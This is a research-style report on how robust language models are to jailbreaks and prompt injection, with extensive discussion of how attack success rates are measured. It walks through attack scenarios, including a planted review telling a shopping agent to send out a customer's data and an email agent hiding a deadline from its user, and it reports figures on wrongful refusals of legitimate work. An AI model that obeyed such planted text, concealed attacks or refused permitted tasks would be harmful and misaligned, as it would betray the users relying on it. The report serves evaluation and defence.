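# Robustness of large language models to adversarial inputs: failure rates, defences and the case of economic agents

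## What is an adversarial input, and who is attacking whom?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and appending it. Developers train these models to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks, and to refuse certain requests. An adversarial input is text, an image or other input that someone designs to make the model do something its developer or user does not want.

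Research on such inputs is part of adversarial machine learning, a field older than language models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says the field studies attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. It adds that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers can give for some of their algorithms, so the evidence for most protections is that they seem to work.

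Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant on a language model, and a user, Maria, asks it to buy a washing machine for no more than £400.

### One stream of text

Software around the model assembles its input: the company's standing instructions, then Maria's request, then product pages, reviews and sellers' messages as the assistant fetches them. The software tags each piece with a role to mark who supplied it. But the pieces form a single token sequence, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the same layers of the network process all of it. Nothing in the architecture separates instructions from the material they refer to.

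Older software had a similar weakness, which programmers have largely fixed. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and treat any outside input as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions to enforce. Tags and warnings help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also finds that they don't provide a hard security boundary.

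Developers rely on training instead. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) sets out the ranking on which the company trains its models: system messages, which carry the provider's rules, come before the developer's messages, the developer's before the user's, and the user's before anything a tool returns. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, give the rule an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions of the i-th role permit, counting from the top. Then:

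Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response lies in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

An instruction therefore counts only if it is compatible with everything above it. If the company forbids the assistant to pass on card numbers and a product review contains a request for Maria's, the assistant can't satisfy both and should ignore the request. But Maria has not named a brand, so an instruction in a review to choose a particular brand conflicts with nothing above it. On a literal reading of the rule, the assistant should follow that instruction. This may be one reason why OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises giving agents specific tasks, since a broad instruction makes it easier for hidden content to mislead them.

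To teach the ranking, Guo and colleagues built tasks in which a high-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as an output format or a secret to keep. A second model writes lower-ranking messages meant to make the model in training break the rule, testing and revising them within a fixed number of tries. A short program then checks whether each response followed the rule, and training rewards those that did. The team also tested the trained model by red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent to find its failures. Against attackers who could adapt, the robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small model from 2025, rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, a large gain but still well short of the protection a parameterised query gives a database.

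According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models also learn from ordinary training data to trust text labelled as system instructions, even where nobody set out to teach this, because recorded conversations mostly show such instructions being obeyed. The labels therefore affect how much a model trusts text, so software that labels a stranger's email as the user's gives the stranger the user's authority.

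Models can identify the role of a passage from its style even when its label is missing or wrong. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. Passages from the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under their correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

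Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist attacks mainly by recognising familiar patterns, and that new wording will keep getting through. Guo and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the strong version of that claim, since their model also improved against kinds of attack absent from its training. But the two findings are compatible, because a model can become better at rejecting unfamiliar attacks and still classify a passage partly by how it sounds.

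### From chatbot to agent

Maria's assistant is an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a code shell, email or a payment account. It works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, such as a request to open a web page, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next call, and this continues until it has an answer for the user. Each pass through the loop can bring in text from strangers and end in an action.

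OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes these attacks using two terms from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, meaning some way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A chatbot that only talks to one user has few of either. For a shopping assistant, every product page is a source and access to the payment account is a sink. David C compares such a system to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he thinks language models are inherently confusable, and he advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets through can do whatever the agent's tools allow.

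A surface is the setting in which an agent meets an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios on three surfaces: 18 with agents that call tools for tasks such as shopping and finance, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard.

### Three attackers

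In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Maria asks the assistant how to make a poison from the cleaning products in its catalogue. It refuses, so she tries one pretext after another until it answers. She gets what she wanted against the developer's intent, and any victim is probably someone outside the conversation. A technique that works across a range of forbidden requests is called a universal jailbreak. It can be hard to judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in their 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that "harmful" content has no formal definition, so researchers often leave the verdict to another language model.

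In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party. For example, someone posts a washing machine review containing an instruction for AI assistants to send the customer's address and order history to an outside account. Maria, the customer, is the victim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection, with the jailbreaker working against the model's designer and the injector against the user. Some researchers also use "prompt injection" for cases where a user's own message imitates the developer's.

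An agent may read a planted instruction and carry on with its task, in which case the attack fails. When an attack succeeds, the user may never find out. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues required attackers to conceal the attack as well as carry it out. In one, an email assistant had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and give the user a summary that omitted it but looked complete. Consumer products face the same threat. Fortune (2025) reported demonstrations in which a few words in a Google Doc could steer the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

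Counterparty manipulation comes from the other side of a deal. The seller's representative, a person or a program, falsely tells Maria's assistant that the washing machine normally costs £600 and that two other buyers are waiting. The assistant pays £390 for a machine that is worth £350 to Maria, so her surplus (her gain compared with walking away) is minus £40. The seller issued no command, every role tag was correct, and the price stayed under her limit.

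A jailbreak and an injection can both be described as low-ranking text overriding high-ranking text, and Guo and colleagues treat them as failures of one hierarchy. The manipulated assistant has kept to the hierarchy, and this difference matters for defence. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* sets out the goal of a model that can read untrusted content for information without giving that content any power over its goals, permissions or tool policies. Maria's assistant could fully meet that standard and still overpay, because it cannot shop without taking some account of what sellers say.

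OpenAI's guidance on agent design discusses a similar case, in which a customer falsely tells a customer service agent that a refund never arrived. The victim here is the company that employs the agent. OpenAI assumes that some lies will succeed, so its remedy is a fixed limit on the refunds the agent can grant. OpenAI also writes that real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, and that a well-made injection is as hard to spot as a lie. The second and third kinds of attack therefore overlap. A usable test for telling them apart is whether the text is meant to give the agent a new task or to distort a decision the agent has authority to make.

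### What the attacker knows and controls

An attack that works for someone with a copy of the model may be out of reach for someone who can only post a review. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With full access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the output shifts with small changes to the input and so guide the search for an attack. At the middle level, the attacker can send any input and see the scores the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text. Anyone can have full access to a model with published weights, while users of a hosted service usually see only text. More access helps less than one might expect, because text changes in whole tokens and a small change of wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language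 models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

Attackers differ in how much of the input they control as well as in how much they know. A jailbreaker writes the entire user message, while an injector may control only one field of one document. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, each participant filled a fixed slot in an email, file or web page. Participants could also see the conversation up to that point, the exact action they had to trigger, and the tools the agent had used so far, though not the tools' full definitions. Few real attackers would know so much, so the organisers describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. The participants' knowledge supports that description, but more skilled attackers might have found more, and the design excludes attacks that unfold over several turns. A seller in a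 negotiation can attack over several turns, because the seller hears each reply before making the next offer.

NIST's taxonomy also covers attackers who tamper with training data or the model itself. In this report, "adversarial inputs" refers to attacks that arrive as input once the model is in use.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is written before its author knows the defence being tested. Researchers often test a new defence with a list of static attacks that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text in response to the defence or the target's earlier answers, then tries again. The attacker can be a person or a program, like the one Guo and colleagues used in training. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition were adaptive attackers, because they could see an attempt fail and rewrite it before submitting anything for judging.

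Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive tests are very informative about security. They follow an old principle of cryptography in assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and has ample computing power. The choice of test can change whether a defence appears secure. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of which had a reported attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attacks counted) close to zero.

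Around 2013 researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier name the wrong object. The altered pictures became known as adversarial examples. The standard version of the problem was narrow, since the attacker could change each pixel only by a small amount, such as 8/255 of its range. Nasr and colleagues recount that, over the following years, variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences. Rando and colleagues judged in 2025 that even this toy problem remained largely unsolved. In 2022 Riley Goodside and Simon Willison publicised attacks that made GPT-3 ignore its instructions. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form of these attacks, and Andy Zou and colleagues applied to text the kind of automated search for attacks already used on pictures.

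Rando and colleagues expect the newer problem to be harder. Nobody has found a limit for text equivalent to the 8/255 bound for images, "harm" is hard to define formally, and people still find worst-case attacks that automated search misses. They also note a contrary view that jailbreaks might be the simpler problem, because a model should never produce certain content in any context, whereas an image classifier must be able to give any answer in the right context. That argument hardly applies to Maria's assistant, which must be able to spend her money and give a seller her address, and the difficulty is telling when it should.

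## How is a failure rate measured, and when can two rates be compared?

Studies differ in what they divide by when they calculate the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose testers plant 100 different instructions, one at a time, in each of 20 product pages that Maria's shopping assistant reads. The assistant obeys in 30 of the 2,000 attempts, all on the same two pages. The ASR is 1.5% if the testers count attempts and 10% if they count pages where at least one attempt worked. The first figure is the chance that a single planted instruction works, and the second is the share of pages that can be exploited by an attacker who can try all 100 instructions.

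In the public competition on agents, participants chose which of their attempts to submit for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which gives an ASR of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. The organisers report the rate per attempt. This rate is biased downward because it includes casual first tries by novices and counts unsubmitted attempts as failures, although no judge reviewed them. The rate per submission is biased upward because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, and had little reason to submit an obvious failure.

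Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, uses another denominator. In a test of agents that work in a web browser, an adaptive attacker gets 100 attempts in each environment, and Anthropic divides the successes by the number of attacks the agent encountered. Models navigate websites differently, and some never reach the page with the trap. With improved safeguards, Opus 4.5 had a rate of 1.4%. Anthropic gives sample sizes of about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so this rate represents about 30 to 45 successes, which could all come from one environment or from many.

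Jailbreak studies usually calculate the failure rate as a share of forbidden requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading here, because it suggests a share of attacks when most studies report the share of goals that the attacker achieved. A study can then raise its ASR by allowing more attempts at each goal.

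### How a rate grows with the number of attempts

The attempt budget, k, is the number of tries an attacker has against one target. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker fails every time with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that, under this formula, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

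The formula fits results for Claude Opus 4.5 fairly well at ten tries but poorly at a hundred. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten tries and 99% within a hundred.

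The formula assumes the same p for every target. In practice some scenarios break easily and others hardly ever. The easy ones fall within the first few tries, after which further tries against them add nothing, and the hard ones keep holding. A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that 63% of the scenarios have a 7.5% chance of breaking at each try and the other 37% never break:

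| Tries allowed | Reported | Same chance everywhere | Two groups of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The close fit shows that variation between scenarios is enough to explain the gap. It proves little else, since two adjustable numbers can match three results in more than one way, and the true spread is probably more gradual.

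These three percentages also show how a rate can lose its unit as people repeat it. Gray Swan's results appear in two charts in the system card, one for indirect prompt injections alone and one that adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The Decoder's article does not specify which chart it uses. Since the rate rises with k, it must be the share of targets broken within k attempts, and the attacks came from a pool Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. VentureBeat, a technology news site, attributes the same three numbers to coding environments. Anthropic's table for coding comes from a different test, with an adaptive attacker, and its figures are much lower: 0.7% at one attempt and 17.5% at 200 in the model's standard mode, and 0.3% and 10.0% when the model reasons at length first.

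The discrepancies were smaller in a later Gray Swan test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports failure rates of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, and 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The formula predicts about 3.0% and 7.2% within 15 attempts. Both predictions are again too high, though the error had fewer attempts over which to grow.

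Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecasting method on this unevenness. They let the success chance differ between requests and assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N:

ASR at N ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

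Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. A small α means that many requests have a success chance near zero, so the rate climbs slowly with more tries. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The team also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another after one try but more successful by the fifteenth.

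Some requests may never break, although a Beta curve implies that all of them eventually do. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests broke on nearly every try, a long tail broke rarely, and many did not break in 100 tries, so its analysis had to include an extra group of requests with a success chance of exactly zero. Researchers cannot feasibly run enough tries to distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in a million, so their forecasts for very large numbers of tries depend on which one they assume.

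A rate "at k" usually counts an attack as successful if at least one of k attempts succeeds, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if all k succeed. At k = 10, an attack that works nine times in ten scores almost 100% under the usual definition and 35% under the strict one. The strict definition is useful for measuring how reliable an attack is, but it is irrelevant to an attacker who needs only one success.

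### How to read a zero

If n independent tests produce no successes, the highest success rate p compatible with that result at the usual 95% level is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The Decoder reports no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards switched on, which is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%.

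Many reported rates of zero rest on fewer cases. In the computer-use test in the Opus 4.5 system card, no attack succeeded against the model with extended reasoning, even with 200 attempts, and Anthropic concluded that it had "fully saturated this benchmark". Every other rate at 200 attempts in that table is a multiple of one fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 scenarios. With no successes in 14 scenarios, the exact upper bound on the rate is 19% (the 3/n approximation is a little too high for such a small n). The other results are just as coarse. Safeguards appear to halve the rate for Opus 4.5 in standard mode, from 28.6% to 14.3%, which is a drop from four scenarios to two. For the older Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9% with safeguards, a difference of one scenario that is quite possibly due to chance.

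The n in the 3/n rule has to count independent cases. Repeated answers to the same request don't count separately, because they reveal a lot about that request but very little about others. In one set of experiments, *Depth, Not Breadth* uses 10,000 answers for each combination of model and attack, with 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Dividing 3 by 10,000 would give a bound of 0.03%, but the paper bases its bound on the 100 requests. For a combination with no successful attacks, that bound is 3.6%, slightly more cautious than the 3% from the 3/n rule because the paper uses a two-sided interval.

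The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations that matter, which they never are. Testers choose scenarios they can think of and build, while a real attacker looks for the one where the model is weakest and may write better attacks. The 2.3% bound therefore applies only to more scenarios of the same kind, against the same attacker.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

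When the target is an agent, a program can often determine whether an attack succeeded. In the competition, a program compared the agent's tool calls or computer actions with the action the attacker had to trigger. A language model also scored whether the agent's final response concealed the attack, and 32 of the 41 scenarios required an attack to pass both checks. A bargaining test doesn't need a judge if it measures profit. Prose answers are much harder to score, and different methods can give very different results for the same answers.

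Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 forbidden requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave this attack 96.0%, the highest score of the eight. A classifier trained on human preferences gave it 62.7%. A separate language model, Qwen3, which scored how specific and convincing the answers were, gave it 2.7%, the lowest score of the eight. The researchers then read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 contained no refusal but only translated the request back into English, which was useless to an attacker.

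When judges disagree, researchers need answers labelled by people to tell which judge is wrong. The two standard measures are precision, the share of answers flagged by the judge that people also consider harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 labelled answers to test two kinds of judge. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it caught nearly all the harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones. Three small general-purpose models had a precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06. A study that relied on the worst of them would have missed 94% of the harmful answers. Gao did not tune the instructions for these models or test any large commercial model, so the low recall is a reason to be wary of small, untuned judges,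 but better ones may do well.

Older results are similar. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with human experts on 88% of cases, while a judge based on BERT, a much smaller and older language model, missed 74% of jailbreaks. The three experts agreed with each other 95% of the time, so a small part of any judge's apparent error comes from disagreement between people.

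In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four models gave under attack, and found that automated judges did little better than chance. These judges included the classifier that Gao found to be 90% accurate. On answers to undisguised requests, its accuracy was as low as 45% for one model and 58% for another.

The difference comes largely from which answers were labelled. Schwinn and colleagues sent an answer to their human labellers only if another automated judge had already flagged it as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which any judge gets right. Their result therefore describes difficult cases and does not show that half of all automated verdicts are wrong. But an ASR counts only answers that a judge has flagged, so these are the cases that matter when deciding how far to trust an ASR.

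Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on a reported rate. Let α now stand for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one answer per request, the expected result is:

reported ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both, but it makes different kinds of mistake on each. For the first system, it counts 76% of successful attacks (the TPR) and 16% of failed attacks (the FPR) as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. For the second, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The reported rates differ by 14 points even though the systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

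False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, and a judge correctly flags 97% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the measured rate will be 5.9%, mostly false alarms. Repeated attempts make this worse, because each extra answer can trigger another false alarm. Schwinn and colleagues examined an attack that draws up to 10,000 answers per request and keeps the one the judge scores as most harmful. In one of their comparisons, this attack had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Gao recommends the same correction. The correction removes only false alarms, so it doesn't help when the judge misses most of the harmful answers, and the precision has to be measured on answers to the same attack.

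An answer correctly judged "harmful" may still not help the attacker. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers assessed whether the model complied, and marked instructions as harmful even if they would fail in practice. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if the answer both violates the safety policy and addresses the request. The StrongREJECT scoring scheme, which Nguyen and colleagues used with Qwen3, grades how useful an answer seems. A refusal scores zero. Otherwise the judge rates specificity s and convincingness c from 1 to 5, and the score is (s + c − 2)/8. But a convincing answer can still be false, and few studies ask an expert whether the instructions would work. Jailbreak rates are therefore best read as how often a model stops refusing. If the judge misses few harmful answers, this is an upper limit on how often the model gives useful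 help.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate quantities that are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They draw an analogy with medicine, where nobody would judge a treatment by comparing one group's two-year survival rate with another group's three-year rate.

Some jailbreak research has compared methods that had different numbers of tries. In a paper that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a method that varied the model's sampling settings had an ASR of 89%, against 31% for a method that searched for a string of characters to append to the request. The first method could use the best of 392 answers to each request, while the second had only one. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least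 once. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, their judge rated at least one answer harmful. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, also with about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little, but a sophisticated attack should at least have to do better than plain repetition.

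Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on how many answers each may draw per request. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewrites the request led an attack based on nested fiction by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers per request and the other only one. When both could draw at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack ran, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Attacks that draw the same number of answers can still differ in effort, since some need a second model or long computations to prepare each try.

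Some test requests may not ask for anything prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues borrowed 160 requests that were meant to violate the providers' usage rules, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers either of the two allowed requests breaks no rule, but its answer can still count as a successful attack.

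Comparisons between developers are harder still. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 against injections on four surfaces and reported results for several attempt budgets. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, on known attacks that arrive through connections to other services, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A single model's rate may also vary by surface. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an ASR of 0% in coding and 78.6% in computer use, both after 200 attempts. Gray Swan used different benchmarks for Opus 4.5, which had a rate of 4.7%, and Opus 5, which had a rate of 0.2%, so these figures don't show that the newer model is more than twenty times as robust. The comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 is much sounder, because both faced the same test with the same attempt budget.

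### Utility and wrongful refusals

A system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Evaluations should therefore report any robustness figure together with the system's utility (the share of legitimate tasks it still completes with its defences in place) and its rate of wrongful refusals (the share of legitimate requests it refuses).

Anthropic's results for its coding tool show how much failures on legitimate requests can change a comparison between two models. The company gave each model 49 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, some on sensitive subjects such as network scanning, and ran each request ten times. With extra safety instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 96.7% of the malicious requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 95.1%, which makes Haiku look slightly safer. But Haiku succeeded on only 86.1% of the 610 legitimate runs, while Sonnet succeeded on 98.2%, so Haiku failed about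 85 times and Sonnet about 11.

Greater safety sometimes reduces utility and sometimes doesn't, so the effect has to be measured each time. The same extra instructions raised the older Opus 4.1's refusal rate from 48.2% to 84.3% and its success rate on legitimate requests from 94.4% to 98.5%. But Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, a later model, refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refuses more legitimate ones.

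Even a low rate of wrongful refusal can block many legitimate messages, because most traffic is harmless. If one message in 10,000 is an attack and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops about 100 legitimate messages for every attack it could catch. For agents, low utility can also make the ASR look better. An assistant that gives up before checkout will never make a fraudulent payment, but it will also fail to buy Maria's washing machine.

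Before relying on a quoted rate, a reader should ask:

- Is it a share of attempts, submissions, requests, scenarios or attacks encountered?
- How many tries did the attacker have at each target, and could the attacker adapt between them?
- Which surface did the test cover, and which safeguards were switched on?
- How many independent scenarios or requests are behind the figure, above all if it is zero?
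- Who or what judged success, and how well does that judge agree with people on answers to this kind of attack?
- Did the attacker obtain anything usable?
- How many legitimate tasks did the same system, with the same settings, complete or wrongly refuse?

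## How often do chat models give way?

An expert with enough time can still jailbreak nearly every chat system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers two years of testing. Its standard was stricter than that of most academic studies. A jailbreak had to extract forbidden information reliably, and the answers had to be about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute has studied more than 30 leading systems but doesn't say how many it tried to jailbreak.

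### What expert hours measure

If every system breaks eventually, an attacker with unlimited time will have a 100% success rate against all of them, so that rate can't be used to tell a strong safeguard from a weak one. The institute therefore measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. An ASR instead measures how often an attacker succeeds with a fixed amount of effort, such as one message or a hundred tries.

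The institute compares two unnamed systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known vulnerability. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The second system would probably have had an ASR near zero on a static list of known attacks, even though it could be broken within a working day. The time also gives some idea of who could carry out the attack. Anyone who finds a published jailbreak can use it, while the institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a new one.

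The 40-fold difference comes from only two systems, possibly from different developers, so it can't establish an industry trend. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some very recent systems. The hours experts need also depend on the skill and luck of a few people, and they cover only the first success. Once someone shares a working jailbreak, other attackers may need only minutes to use it, until the developer blocks it.

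In spring 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked over several turns when the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

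The six-hour and seven-hour figures cover different topics, so the lower one isn't necessarily a step back. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, put the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. If cyber requests were among the 10-minute topics in 2025, six hours is a large improvement.

Expert hours may become a less useful measure of robustness as attackers automate their work, because much of their cost is then computing time. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.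 FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both cost far less to jailbreak. FAR.AI reports that costs varied more than a hundredfold across the models, so the cheapest jailbreak presumably cost less than about $140. The $14,000 figure reflects only the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and someone with a better attack might pay less.

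Developers now run such searches themselves. OpenAI reports in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 GPUs running for a year. This figure measures the defender's effort rather than the model's failure rate, but few attackers could afford a search on that scale.

### One message or a whole conversation

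Many safety tests send a model one message and judge its reply. A real attacker can respond to a refusal, ask for something milder first, or approach the subject over several messages. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Each model received 2,006 single messages and about 466 adaptive multi-turn attacks.

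| Model | ASR, single messages | ASR, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The other six models, four from Anthropic and two small versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12% and 16%.

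Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in alarming results. The ranges and gaps they report match those recalculated from the individual rates. But they overstate the results in their subtitle, where they write that closed models "collapse" under iterative pressure. Eight of the 15 models had a multi-turn rate below 17%, and Amazon's three Nova models did better in conversation than against single messages.

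The table can't show how much of each gap comes from the conversation itself. The two halves of the test used different prompts, and Cisco chose many of the single messages because they were already known to work well. The Nova models may have done so badly on single messages because they are unusually weak against the kinds of attack Cisco chose. Conley and Chang call their comparison descriptive and make no causal claim.

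Small differences in the multi-turn column also mean little. The 6,986 multi-turn attacks come from 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model. The margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about 4 percentage points either way if every attack is an independent case, but about 9 if only the conversations are independent. The rates for Anthropic's five models, 11% to 16%, are therefore too close to rank the models, but the gap between 16% and 73% is far too large to be chance.

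The comparison within Grok 4.1 Fast is cleaner because only one setting changed between runs of the same test. Switching on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, halved its multi-turn rate. A company that switches reasoning off to save time or money could unknowingly double its exposure.

Attack success depended much more on the model than on the attacker's conversational strategy. Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies, whose average success rates ranged from 20% to 30%. Within each strategy, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

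All these rates depend on Cisco's own process for labelling successes. Conley and Chang took the labels as given and do not report the labels' error rate or how many labels humans checked. They also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might add.

### Reasoning models as attackers

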